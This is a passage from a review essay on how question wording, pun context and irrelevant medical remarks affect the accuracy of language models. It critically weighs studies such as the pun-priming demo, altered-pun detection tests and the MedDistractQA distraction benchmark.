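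GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the answers, so a question that confuses it may affect both. This is clearest for the answerability label. GPT-4o labelled "Beyoncé would take a break from music in which year?" as unanswerable, although it has a factual answer, 2010. If the label partly reflects whether GPT-4o knows the answer, that would help explain why it did better on questions labelled "answerable".

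Watson and colleagues assume that labelling mistakes are random and therefore make the effects look smaller than they are. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) disputes this assumption for labels made by language models, because the models' mistakes tend to go with other properties of the text. Such mistakes can push an estimate in any direction, or even reverse its sign. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and found that even the best models' labels led to a wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses. Wrong conclusions were less likely for large effects, so labelling mistakes threaten the result for polysemous words more than the one for lack of specificity.

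GPT-4o labels questions consistently, though consistent labels can still be wrong. In *No One Size Fits All*, a related paper by the same team (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a slightly later version of the model labeled 1,000 questions five times each, and about 99% of the labels agreed.

A more serious problem, which also affects AmbigQA, is that the marking can count a valid second reading as an error. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* gives an example from TriviaQA, one of the test sets that Watson and colleagues used. The question is who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride". Gemini 2.5 Flash named Wagner, who did write "Here Comes the Bride", but the reference answer was Mendelssohn. Such questions are not rare. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rejected 86 of 250 questions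 from HotpotQA, which supplied about 72,000 of the questions in the GPT-4o study. In the reading tests they checked, the usual fault was a question too open for anyone to list every acceptable answer.

This kind of marking overstates the effect of lack of specificity on the number of false statements. It matters less when counting unhelpful answers, because a user who meant Mendelssohn is not helped by a true statement about Wagner.

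### Comparing similar questions

The odds ratios in the table don't account for which test set a question came from, so a feature could look harmful just because it is common in a hard set. When Watson and colleagues refitted the model, leaving out one test set at a time, the signs for the main features did not change, so no single set explains the pattern.

Their matching analysis is a stronger check. For each feature, they estimated how likely each question was to have it, given the question's other features, its test set and the form of the test. They then sorted the questions into ten bands by this estimate and, within each band, compared those that had the feature with those that did not. In a second method, they compared all the questions together, giving more weight to those that were unusual for their group (with or without the feature). The ranges in the last column of the table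 come from these two methods.

Among all questions, the median predicted risk was 10 points higher for those with a polysemous word. Matching reduced this difference to about 1.5 points, so most of it was associated with other properties of the questions. For lack of specificity, matching reduced the gap from 42 points to about 20, which is still large.

The method works only if questions with and without a feature are otherwise alike. Watson and colleagues measured this as the share of questions whose estimated chance of having the feature lay between 5% and 95%. It was essentially 100% for polysemous words, 97% for clause complexity and 81% for lack of specificity. It was only 34% for answerability and negation and 13% for excessive details, so they reported no matched differences for these. Excessive details is the feature closest to the irrelevant context in later experiments. Its definition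 gives the example of a request to define mitosis that mentions a blue notebook from a trip to Italy. Because only about 2% of the questions had this feature and the overlap was so low, its odds ratio of 1.28 is weak evidence about clutter.

Matching also cannot correct for unmeasured factors, such as how obscure the fact is, which probably mattered in *Knowing but Not Showing* too. Watson and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations, not proof of cause.

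### Why nested clauses may not be the cause

Clause complexity has the second-largest odds ratio among the harmful features, but in the same regression a higher number of clauses goes with lower risk (an odds ratio of 0.77). Watson and colleagues suggest that richer structure sometimes supplies useful context. Another possible explanation is that the clause count, like their measure of length, included any passage supplied with the question. A high count would then often mean that the answer was in the prompt.

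Questions with nested clauses also tend to be harder. One HotpotQA question asks for the guitarist of a band identified only as one that Terry Kirkbride performed with. Answering it would still take two facts if the sentence were split in two.

Cho and colleagues directly tested how removing nested clauses affects accuracy, using questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in the original wording but got wrong in one to three of five paraphrases. Average accuracy was 68.2% with the rewriting and 68.1% without it. This suggests that nested clauses are mostly a sign of a difficult question, although GPT-4o's rewrites may also lose something that the question needed.

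*Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) tested models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. For every model, the problems it got wrong had more complex grammar than those it got right. Some of the wrong answers became correct after the problems were rephrased, but the experiment counted only changes from wrong to right, and some answers would have become correct on a second attempt without rephrasing. In *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026), which covers five models on software-requirements tasks, measures of subordinate clauses did little to predict performance. Long strings of compound nouns were the most consistently harmful feature.

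### Double meanings and missing details

GPT-4o attached the polysemy label to 38% of all questions, far more than can depend on an unresolved double meaning. For example, it labelled "Who supervised the sting operation that implicated Evelyn Dawn Knight?" because "supervised" can have different meanings, though it said the word refers here to oversight. That question should not have had the label under the study's own definition. Including unambiguous questions like this one makes the average effect smaller. If only one labelled question in ten were truly ambiguous, and the rest were unaffected, an overall difference of 1.5 points would mean a difference of about 15 points for the ambiguous ones.

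The two labels also overlap. GPT-4o marked "What division is the Canadian Army Doctrine of?" as lacking specificity because the meaning of "division" was unclear, which is a case of polysemy. The regression holds the other features constant, so when a double meaning makes a question unclear, it attributes much of the harm to lack of specificity. The low odds ratio shows that a word with several meanings adds little risk if the question is otherwise specific.

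That is plausible, because current models are good at working out word senses from context. *Inspicio* (2026), a paper on word senses in historical languages, reports that in earlier tests GPT-4o came close to specialised systems at this task but did worse than expert human annotators. The average may not hold for every vocabulary, so medical words with double meanings need their own tests.

Watson and colleagues advise users to add missing constraints, state what they want done, and always resolve double meanings, such as Java the language and Java the island. Their figures support adding constraints much more strongly than resolving double meanings. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o clear up vague references using only what was already in the question, which can't supply details the user left out. Average accuracy fell from 68.1% to 66.1%.

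Supplying the missing detail seems to help. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, language models rewrote underspecified questions to make them specific. On those from Natural Questions, GPT-4o's overlap score with the reference answers rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 38.8% to 50.0%. These gains are upper limits, because the rewriting models were given the reference answers and told to write questions that fit them.

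The best evidence on newer models comes from removing a detail from a question. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions with and without the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification on about a third of the shortened questions. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Among cases where a model answered both versions, 97 answers changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right.

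The pooled odds ratio was 1.69, ranging from 1.12 for Nemotron 3 Super to 2.09 for Gemma 3 27B. All five models did worse when a detail was missing, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4o. The size of the effect depends heavily on what is missing, because some of the shortened questions still pointed to one answer and others could have been about almost anyone. Sadi and colleagues also graded responses to both versions against the same answer, so a correct statement about a chief other than Geronimo counted as an error.

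## Puns in the context and puns with the double meaning removed

A model must recognize both meanings of a pun to understand it. Some researchers put puns in the context and check whether the model then makes its own. Others replace a pun's key word, which removes the double meaning but keeps the sentence's familiar form, and check whether the model still calls it a pun.

### Completing a sentence after two puns

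The main experiment with puns in the context is Neural Mechanics' *Do LLMs Know What a Pun Is?*, a research demo for David Bau's course on the internal workings of neural networks. It uses sentences missing their last word, such as "The dangerous iPhone was arrested and charged with". Most readers would add "assault" or "theft". The punning answer is "battery", which is both a crime and a part of a phone.

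The team had Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT write and rate about 1,000 such jokes. Claude then repaired the weak ones, and the team finished the editing by hand, leaving 205 jokes. Five of Meta's Llama models completed each sentence 21 times with no context. If an ending was not on the team's lists, Claude classified it as literal, punning or neither.

The models completed some puns far more often than others. Every model completed one about an arctic navigator who knew how to break the "ice", since hardly any other word fits. For "The crab never shared his toys because he was", the two smallest models always wrote "greedy" and the largest always wrote "shellfish". On 88 of the 205 sentences, all the models almost always missed the pun. In one of these, about a tailor who could have won his court case with an excellent "suit", they always wrote "lawyer".

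For the main test, the team took 50 of these literal-leaning sentences and put two other jokes before each. The added jokes ended with ordinary words in one version and with puns in the other. In the pun version for the iPhone sentence, for example, a dieter went to the paint store "to get thinner" and two antennas had a wedding with "excellent reception". The versions differ only in these endings, so their length and subject matter are almost the same. The table gives the percentage of completions that were puns.

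| Model | No context, all 205 jokes | After literal sentences, 50 jokes | After puns, same 50 jokes | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36 | 14 | 52 | +38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 14 | 50 | +36 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 41 | 22 | 64 | +42 |

Psychologists call this kind of effect priming, where earlier material makes a related response more likely. In the three larger models, literal endings fell from 70–74% to 26–42%.

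### How much the demo shows

With 50 sentences per context, 2 points is one sentence. Llama 3.1 8B made four puns after literal sentences and five after puns, which is compatible with anything from a 9-point fall to a 13-point rise. Llama 3.1 70B went from 7 puns to 26. If the two contexts count as separate samples, the margin of error on that 38-point difference is

1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 / 50 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 50) ≈ 0.17,

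or 17 points either way. Comparing the two completions of each sentence would probably narrow it. Chance therefore cannot explain the whole rise, or the gap between the 8B and 70B models. But it easily covers the differences between +36, +38 and +42, so the demo does not show that the effect keeps growing above 70 billion parameters.

Neural Mechanics describes a "phase transition" between 8B and 70B, with a 19-fold increase in the effect. The denominator of that ratio is a single sentence, so one more pun from the 8B model would have halved it. The demo tested only four model sizes, with none between 8B and 70B. Without context, the pun rate rises more gradually as the models get larger.

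The scoring can also produce a sudden jump. All the percentages for the 50 jokes are even numbers, as they would be if each prompt got one completion. If that was the model's most likely completion, a steady rise in the probability of "battery" would not affect the score until "battery" became more likely than "assault". Miller describes this problem with temperature 0. Measuring the probabilities would show whether the small models responded to the puns at all.

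Neural Mechanics also calls the small models "pun-blind", which is an overstatement. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A good pun is its own reword*, asked eight models to write puns on a given word with two meanings. Human judges found that the four models with 7 billion parameters succeeded in 6–20% of attempts, and in 28–37% when the prompt also supplied a few other words from a person's pun on the same word. Small models can evidently make puns if the prompt provides enough of the material, though they may sometimes have been recalling the original joke.

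Even a reliable shift would not show that the 70B models recognise puns. Models readily continue patterns in their context, and each sentence here ends with a word connected to something named earlier in it, as "thinner" is to the paint store and "reception" is to the antennas. A model that only continued this pattern could produce "battery" without recognising the joke, because the word is connected with iPhones and can follow "charged with". Models also tend to copy words from their context, but that can't be the reason here because "battery" does not appear in it.

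It is debatable how different this is from understanding the pun, which mostly requires finding a word that suits both halves of the sentence. Some controls would still help. The added sentences could end with a related word that has only one meaning, such as "hammer" in a sentence about a carpenter. If those raised the rate of "battery" as much as puns do, double meanings would not explain the increase. Adding jokes without puns would test whether a humorous tone is enough.

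The most useful control would be target sentences with no possible pun. If, after two puns, the model wrote that a dangerous toaster was charged with "crumbs", it would be following the pattern blindly. If it wrote "assault" for the toaster and "battery" for the iPhone, it would be using the second meaning.

The main test also did not include a run without added sentences. The 50 targets came from the jokes on which the models almost never punned, yet the larger models punned on 14–22% of them after literal sentences. Perhaps a joke's set-up suggests humour even when an ordinary word completes it.

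### Replacing the word that carries the pun

Zangari and Marcuzzo tested whether models notice when a pun no longer works. Their opening example is a joke that begins "Old LLMs never die" and relies on the double meaning of "attention", which is also the name of a component of language models. They replaced "attention" with "ukulele", which kept the form of the joke but removed the second meaning. GPT-4o still called it a pun and explained it by pairing "ukulele" with a word that does not sound enough like it.

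For the full test, they replaced the pun word in each of 200 puns in four ways. In "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", for example, "dragon" also suggests "drag on". They replaced it with "brag gone", which sounds similar; "wyvern", a near-synonym of "dragon"; "prolong", a synonym of "drag on"; and the random word "tick". The right answer is always that the altered sentence contains no pun. The table gives each model's percentage of right answers, using the prompt that worked best for it in earlier tests.

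| Model | Sound-alike ("brag gone") | Synonym of pun word ("wyvern") | Synonym of hidden word ("prolong") | Random word ("tick") | Original puns | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33 | 37 | 59 | 58 | 93 | 99 |
| Mistral 3 24B | 37 | 29 | 44 | 53 | 89 | 90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 35 | 52 | 49 | 91 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19 | 26 | 41 | 33 | 93 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 26 | 35 | 42 | 100 | 85 |
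| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B | 10 | 29 | 39 | 34 | 96 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12 | 18 | 25 | 22 | 97 | 89 |

Sound-alike replacements were the hardest for six of the seven models. In Cardiff University's *Why the long interface?* (2025), Mohammad Taher Pilehvar, a co-author of the paper, says success can drop to 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. That comparison is misleading, because a set of sentences without puns measures only how often a model wrongly says yes. A model that always said yes would score 0% on that set and 100% on the original puns.

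GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can partly distinguish real puns from spoiled ones, but they label far too many spoiled ones as puns. GPT-4o labelled 93% of the real puns as puns, but also about two-thirds of the sound-alike versions and just over 40% of those with a random word. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were nearly 100%, 90% and 58%.

The results depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o correctly rejected 9% of the sound-alike versions when asked a plain yes-or-no question, 13% when also given a definition of puns and six examples, and 33% when it also had to name the two words behind any pun. Mistral 3 did worse on the random sentences as the prompt grew. It correctly rejected 90% of them with the plain question, 38% with the definition and examples, and 26% when it also had to give the two words and their meanings.

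Some of the labels are debatable. "Brag gone" still sounds something like "drag on", so a lenient reader might count it as a bad pun, and Zangari and Marcuzzo acknowledge that some altered sentences may be accidental puns. A random word is much less likely to create one. Since R1 still found a pun in 58% of the sentences with a random word, disputed labels can't explain the whole result.

The bias seems to depend on the sentence looking like a joke. Most models did well on the random sentences. In a text-only comparison in *Words at Play* (2026), a study of spoken puns, GPT-4o had no false positives and missed 8% of the real puns. MiniCPM, a much smaller model, also had no false positives but missed more than half of the real puns, so not every model overdetects them.

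### Familiar sentence patterns

To find out which features of a sentence suggest a pun, Zangari and Marcuzzo looked for phrases that were more common in puns than in other sentences. They searched PunEval, a collection that Xu and colleagues had refined from an older set of puns, proverbs and other jokes. They settled on six patterns:

- "Old … never die, they just …"
- "I used to … but …"
- "Doctor, Doctor …"
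- "She was only a … daughter, but …"
- sentences that begin "When the …"
- sentences about someone called Tom, as in "said Tom cannily"

In the part of PunEval kept for testing, 171 of the 173 sentences with one of these patterns were puns. A model could therefore score well on these sentences by recognising the pattern and ignoring the meaning.

They then assembled 100 puns and 100 non-puns for each pattern. One pair is "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" and the same sentence with "chaotic" in place of "a joke". GPT-4o's precision, the share of its claimed puns that were real, fell from 98% on PunEval to 80% on these examples, and R1's fell from 85% to 70%.

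Precision also depends on how many puns a test contains, so the share of non-puns that a model wrongly accepts is a better measure. Calculated from the published scores, that share is about 2% for GPT-4o on PunEval and 25% on the new set. For R1, it rose from about 23% to 45%. GPT-4o also recognised more of the real puns (88%, up from 79%), as we would expect if the patterns make it more likely to label a sentence a pun, whatever the sentence means.

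Only some of the patterns had this effect. "Old … never die", "I used to … but" and "Doctor, Doctor" led every model to make many false claims. "When the" caused few problems, and "Tom" led to mistakes in both directions. The "daughter" pattern misled some models much more than others. GPT-4o wrote many of the non-puns and some of the puns, which may have made the test easier for it than for the other models.

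Results from RoBERTa-large, a much older and smaller model, also suggest that PunEval rewards shallow cues. Zangari and Marcuzzo trained it on part of PunEval and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real puns found, was 92.5, about as high as GPT-4o's best. On two other sets, in which every non-pun was a reworded pun, RoBERTa scored 64.0 and 65.7, slightly below the 66.7 it would have scored by always answering "pun". GPT-4o scored 86.9 and 83.3 on these sets, so it must use something beyond the cues RoBERTa learned.

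Another problem is that well-known jokes may have been in a model's training data, so Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2025) wrote 350 new puns for *What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?* (the answer is "dogma"). They tested whether models could understand such puns, solve them and write their own, and most models did worse than people. On the four measures in their published leaderboard, people scored between 82 and 95. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came close to people on only one measure (90, against their 95) and scored about 13, 21 and 59 on the others. Poor results on new puns suggest that familiarity helps with old ones, though the new puns may be harder.

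### Explanations for puns that are not there

When a model labels an altered sentence a pun, it usually has to invent a second meaning. For the fairy-tale sentence that ends in "wyvern", one model's explanation was a play on "wizen", to become dry or shrivelled. Nothing in the sentence suggests shrivelling, and the two words do not sound alike. Another altered sentence described a decision to take up rock climbing as "preset-pit-toes", in place of "precipitous". Llama 3.3's explanation gave this expression an invented meaning, ready to jump or spring into action.

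Five native English speakers examined a sample of 80 such false claims from each of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and R1. The most common fault, a claimed meaning that nothing else in the sentence supported, appeared in 66 of GPT-4o's explanations, 49 of Llama's and 50 of R1's. The next most common was pairing words that neither sounded nor looked alike (50, 39 and 27). The models less often gave a word a meaning it does not have (9, 17 and 8).

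Some explanations had a basis in the original pun. One altered joke asks whether a computer-literate dog's bark would "be worse than his octet", where the original word was presumably "byte". R1 explained it as a play on "octet" and "bite", which is wrong for the altered sentence but fits the original joke. Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that models may be restoring the original pun when processing the text. A person who knew the original might do the same, though most would probably notice that the joke no longer worked.

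Models also have trouble with sound in real puns, even when they recognise that a sentence is a pun. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini Pro recognised 98% of sound-based puns in one test, but named the hidden word in only 42% of its explanations, compared with 97% of explanations written by people.

In *PunGraph*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B to supply the hidden word, and its wrong answers often sounded little like the pun word. They then gave small models a list of similar-sounding words to choose from or, for puns on a single word, a list of dictionary meanings, and the scores improved. But they gave these lists only for answers they knew to be wrong, so the scores could not fall, and some answers might have improved on a second attempt without a list.

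The experiment with altered puns has no human score to compare with the models' scores. The five annotators knew the claims they saw were false and had to say what was wrong with them. In a pilot, they agreed only moderately. Zangari and Marcuzzo then added two questions about accidental puns, but dropped them from the final study because the replies were inconsistent. It is therefore uncertain how many of the altered sentences ordinary readers would reject.

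### Puns lost in translation

Translation provides a better comparison with people because it often destroys puns unintentionally. *Puns Lost in Translation* (Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps, 2026) collected French translations of English puns from people and automatic systems. Native French speakers trained in translation judged whether each machine translation still contained wordplay. One English pun says that chip sellers "don't get the dough" unless their products sell. Translating "dough" with the ordinary French word for money loses the wordplay, but "croûte" keeps it because it means both a crust and, informally, a living.

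The human judges found wordplay in 44% of the most recent set of machine translations. GPT-5.1 found it in 64%, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B in 83%, and Qwen3-4B in 94%. GPT-5.1 wrongly found wordplay in about 45% of the translations that had lost it, and Gemini 3 Flash in about 75%, but they missed it in only 11% and 7% of those that had kept it. Newer models had replaced GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash by the time the paper appeared in November 2026, but both are more recent than any model Zangari and Marcuzzo tested, and both still showed the bias.

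A single annotator judged most of the machine translations, which is a weakness. On a separate sample of 598 translations, two annotators agreed closely about wordplay, so inconsistent judging is unlikely to explain gaps of 20 to 50 points.

Ermakova and colleagues suggest the models may assume that wordplay in the English carries over into the French. But the prompt for this question contained only the French text, so a model could make that assumption only if it recognised the English joke behind the French. The wording of the prompt may have mattered more. The researchers told the model that it was an expert in French wordplay and then asked whether the text was "a wordplay", which may encourage it to answer yes.

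### Leading questions

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of such wording by asking eight models about the same sentences with two prompts, one leaning towards "pun" and the other towards "non-pun". GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly rejected 22% of 633 non-puns with the first prompt and 73% with the second, while the share of real puns it recognised fell from 99% to 85%. With so many sentences, chance can't explain a shift that large. GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, changed much less, rejecting 63% of the non-puns with the first prompt and 68% with the second.

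Giving the models a definition of puns and six examples made most of them more consistent. GPT-3.5's rates became 61% and 75%, and GPT-4 Turbo's became 76% and 77%. Gemini Pro's rate still went from 46% to 88%, so this does not reliably fix the inconsistency.

*I See What You Did There* (2026) repeated the comparison with puns that combine a picture and text. On puns based on sound, one open model correctly rejected 21% of non-puns when the prompt leaned towards "pun" and 68% when it leaned the other way. The same change lowered its recognition of real puns from 94% to 67%. The wording hardly affected some other models, but they still called most non-puns puns, so a leading question can't be the only cause of the bias.

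A question can also assume a particular answer. Ermakova and colleagues show two replies from Gemini about the sentence "I think my learning curve has turned into a circle". Gemini explained the pun when asked to, but when asked why the sentence is not a pun, it replied that no word has two senses here and that the sentence is an extended metaphor. Each prompt instructed the model to argue one side, so we can't tell from these replies how it would have answered a neutral question. The sentence is also a borderline case. Still, a user who asks for an explanation of a pun will probably get one, whether or not there is a pun to explain. *Confirmation, Framing, and Position Biases in LLM Responses* (Ermakova, Firsov and Kamps, 2026) reports the same tendency to go along with a user's premise in five families of open models.

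### Making puns and claiming to find them

Puns in the context make larger models more likely to produce puns, and the familiar form of a pun makes models more likely to label a sentence as containing one. These effects are separate. Two puns in the context hardly changed how often Llama 3.1 8B completed a sentence with a pun, yet it labeled nearly twice as many French translations as containing wordplay as the human judges did. That count includes replies of a bare "O", 30% of the total, which Ermakova and colleagues read as the start of "oui". Llama 3.3 70B shows both effects. Puns in the context raised its rate of punning from 14% to 50%, and it classified between about half and three-quarters of the altered puns as puns, depending on the type of replacement.

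Neither effect means a pun will make a model answer an unrelated question wrongly. The pun "battery" is an acceptable way to complete the iPhone sentence, and the questions in the recognition tests are about the possible pun itself. Experiments with medical terms used non-literally come closer to testing whether wordplay interferes with a separate task.

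## Medical terms used in jokes and small talk

Software that drafts notes from recorded medical appointments will pick up medical words used in passing, as when a patient mentions being born under the sign of Cancer. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such remarks affect a model's medical answers. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, they added one irrelevant sentence to each question in MedQA, a multiple-choice test in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and called the altered test MedDistractQA.

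For each question, GPT-4o wrote a sentence that was irrelevant to the case but used a medical term from a randomly chosen wrong answer. One version used the term non-literally, as in "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer". The other kept the medical meaning but applied it to a bystander, as in "My aunt's fish had a heart attack".

In one question, a six-year-old boy has painful urination and red urine, and the model has to identify the type of virus responsible. The right answer is a double-stranded DNA virus, which fits adenovirus, a known cause of bloody bladder infections. One wrong answer is a single-stranded DNA virus. In the added sentence, the patient jokingly compares the twisted plot of a favourite mystery novel to single-stranded DNA.

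GPT-4o chose single-stranded DNA. In its reasoning, it called the joke a "hint" and "a direct clue", even though it noted that parvovirus, the single-stranded DNA virus it was referring to, doesn't usually cause urinary infections. In a bystander example, a man smelling of alcohol had collapsed outside his apartment, and his aunt mentioned a friend who carries candy for low blood sugar. GPT-4o diagnosed low blood sugar and cited the candy.

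### How much accuracy fell

Vishwanath and colleagues tested 29 models at temperature 0. The table gives the average loss for each group in percentage points.

| Group | Models | Loss with non-literal terms | Loss with bystander remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General open models | 18 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Medical open models | 3 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Proprietary models | 8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

Individual models lost 2.2 to 17.8 points of accuracy with non-literal terms and 1.3 to 17.9 with bystander remarks. The smallest losses could be due to chance, but the larger ones are too big for that. MedQA has 1,273 test questions, and if 8% of a model's answers changed between right and wrong, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.6 points. Proprietary reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 lost the least accuracy.

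In *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models on the self-assessment* (2025), Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues repeated the non-literal version with 2,904 neurosurgery exam questions. All 28 models lost accuracy, by 5.6 to 20.4 points for general open models and 1.4 to 6.7 for proprietary ones. The effect is therefore not limited to MedQA, though the same team wrote the sentences in the same way.

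Both papers say that models lack a doctor's ability to filter out irrelevant details, but neither study tested doctors on the altered questions. Doctors would probably do better, but how much better is unknown.

### Whether the double meaning matters

Bystander remarks contain no wordplay, yet they harmed the chatbots' answers almost as much as non-literal terms did. This is the study's best evidence that puns are not the main problem.

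*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open model set-ups on MedDistractQA and on a harder set created for the paper, MEDQA-TD. For MEDQA-TD, the open model gpt-oss-120b wrote up to eight sentences for each wrong answer, and Hong and colleagues kept the one that pushed that model furthest towards a wrong answer. Two doctoral students in epidemiology reviewed 100 of the questions and judged that none of the added sentences changed the right answer. The table gives accuracy without an added sentence (in per cent) and the percentage points lost with each kind of added sentence.

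| Model | No added sentence | MedDistractQA: non-literal | MedDistractQA: bystander | MEDQA-TD: non-literal | MEDQA-TD: bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 22.5 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 23.0 | 24.6 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 51.5 | 11.4 | 12.9 | 20.9 | 24.0 |
| Falcon3 10B | 58.4 | 12.2 | 12.0 | 24.5 | 29.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.9 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
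| MedGemma 27B | 73.3 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 21.1 | 21.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 74.6 | 8.1 | 10.1 | 19.8 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 | 14.0 | 12.3 | 27.0 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 77.5 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 19.2 | 21.7 |
| Average | 65.7 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 21.9 | 23.8 |

Non-literal terms did slightly more harm than bystander remarks on MedDistractQA and slightly less on MEDQA-TD. If a double meaning added much to the effect, non-literal terms should have done more harm on both. This comparison is rougher than the one with the iPhone jokes because the two versions differ in more than whether the term is literal. A closer test would use the same term in nearly the same sentence, once as a joke and once literally.

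### The pull of a named answer

Both kinds of sentence suggest a wrong answer. If this causes the new errors, they should cluster on that answer, as in the introduction's train example.

Adding a MEDQA-TD sentence to a question made models more likely to choose the answer the sentence was written to suggest. Qwen3-8B chose that answer on 18–19% of questions without the sentence, compared with 53% when the sentence used a non-literal term and 60% when it was a bystander remark. Across the nine set-ups, such answers became 2.4 to 3.6 times as common.

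Hong and colleagues also wrote sentences that suggested the right answer, and accuracy rose in all five models they tested. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 63% to 82% with non-literal terms and to 86% with bystander remarks, although these sentences contained no more medical evidence than the harmful ones.

Experiments need a control in which the non-literal medical term is not among the answer options, to separate the effect of naming an option from the effect of mentioning any medical term. Vishwanath and colleagues partly did this in a supplementary test that added the same sentence to every question, so its medical term would match an option only by chance, but they do not address the results in their discussion. Hong and colleagues ruled out such matches by taking a distractor from another question and checking that it shared no significant word with the options. They added it to a case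 that already had its own distractor, then blocked the model's access to one sentence at a time, which has about the same effect as deleting it. Blocking the borrowed sentence changed the answer in 10–14% of questions, compared with 8–10% for an ordinary sentence from the case and 31–42% for the question's own distractor. A stray medical term therefore has little effect unless it points to an option. A cleaner test would add the borrowed sentence to a case with no other distractor.

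Three borrowed sentences raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points, because they diluted the effect of the harmful one. All nine set-ups did worst when the distractor came at the end of the case, just before the question. Moving it to the middle or the start recovered 4 to 10 points.

The shift toward the suggested answer is therefore systematic in the strictest sense, because it is predictable, and it occurred in every model tested. It is harder to predict which questions will be affected. Of the questions on which a MEDQA-TD sentence moved at least one of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to the answer it suggested, only about 35% moved both.

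Distractors changed these two models' answers more often when the models were less sure to begin with. Hong and colleagues took the questions that the models answered correctly without a distractor and ranked them by how far the right answer led the targeted one. With a distractor, the models switched to the targeted answer on 57–78% of the questions in the quarter with the narrowest lead and 10–25% in the quarter with the widest.

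This may also explain why distraction affects weaker models more. They have fewer right answers to lose, but more of those answers are only narrowly favored over a wrong one. In the MedDistractQA study, the correlation between baseline accuracy and resistance to distraction was 0.76 for non-literal terms and 0.70 for bystander remarks.

### Small talk without medical terms

Ordinary small talk has less effect on strong models. In *Does small talk with a medical provider affect ChatGPT’s medical counsel?*, Safrai, Azaria and colleagues (2024) inserted a remark such as "The person biked to the park and watched the birds for an hour" after every sentence of 122 licensing-exam questions. GPT-4's scores did not change. GPT-3.5's score fell from 72.1% to 68.9% on multiple-choice questions, which could be chance, and from 61.5% to 44.3% when it answered in its own words.

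Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, ran a similar test on nine open models. They added ten everyday sentences to each of 512 MedQA cases and gave no answer options. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 38.9% to 29.5%. The drops for the two strongest models, gpt-oss-120b (80.9% to 79.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (72.6% to 70.5%), could be due to chance. Adding blank space instead of the sentences did not significantly lower accuracy in the two models tested that way, so the words rather than the extra length caused the loss.

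One of the added sentences mentioned that a patient with kidney failure had put in granite countertops. Llama 3.1 8B reasoned that granite contains silica and that silica exposure is a risk factor for a rare kidney complication of scleroderma, so it diagnosed that complication. gpt-oss-120b dismissed the countertops as "Not relevant" and diagnosed the more likely cause, cholesterol released into the blood by a recent heart procedure. A weak model can evidently treat an irrelevant detail as evidence even when the detail names none of the possible answers.

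### Whether exam questions teach models to look for clues

Exam writers choose every detail of a question, so a model that has learned from many such questions may treat an odd sentence as a clue. Cai and colleagues say that MedQA cases contain only medically relevant sentences, unlike real consultations, where earlier researchers judged less than 20% of the words to be medically significant. GPT-4o described the DNA joke as a "hint provided in the question", which is what we would expect from a model applying exam habits.

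The evidence for this explanation is weak. If training on medical exam questions caused the distraction, models with extra medical training might be more distractible, but Vishwanath and colleagues found no significant difference. Meerkat, a medically trained version of Llama 3 8B, was more resistant than the original. However, the comparison included only three medical models, and general models were probably trained on many exam questions too.

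A model can also recognise a detail as irrelevant and still use it. One case from Hong and colleagues includes the sentence "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers", and one wrong answer is "teardrop cells", a type of misshapen blood cell. Llama 3.1 8B called the parrot a red herring in its reasoning, then used it as a clue and chose teardrop cells. Exam habits may contribute to the effect, but a mistaken belief that the parrot matters can't fully explain it. Presenting the same case as an exam question and as a consultation transcript would directly test the role of exam habits.

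### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant details

Telling models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference on the non-literal questions in MedDistractQA. Hong and colleagues tried a mild version of this instruction ("Feel free to ignore irrelevant conditions in the problem description") on three models, and accuracy on the two distractor sets changed by −1.1 to +0.5 points.

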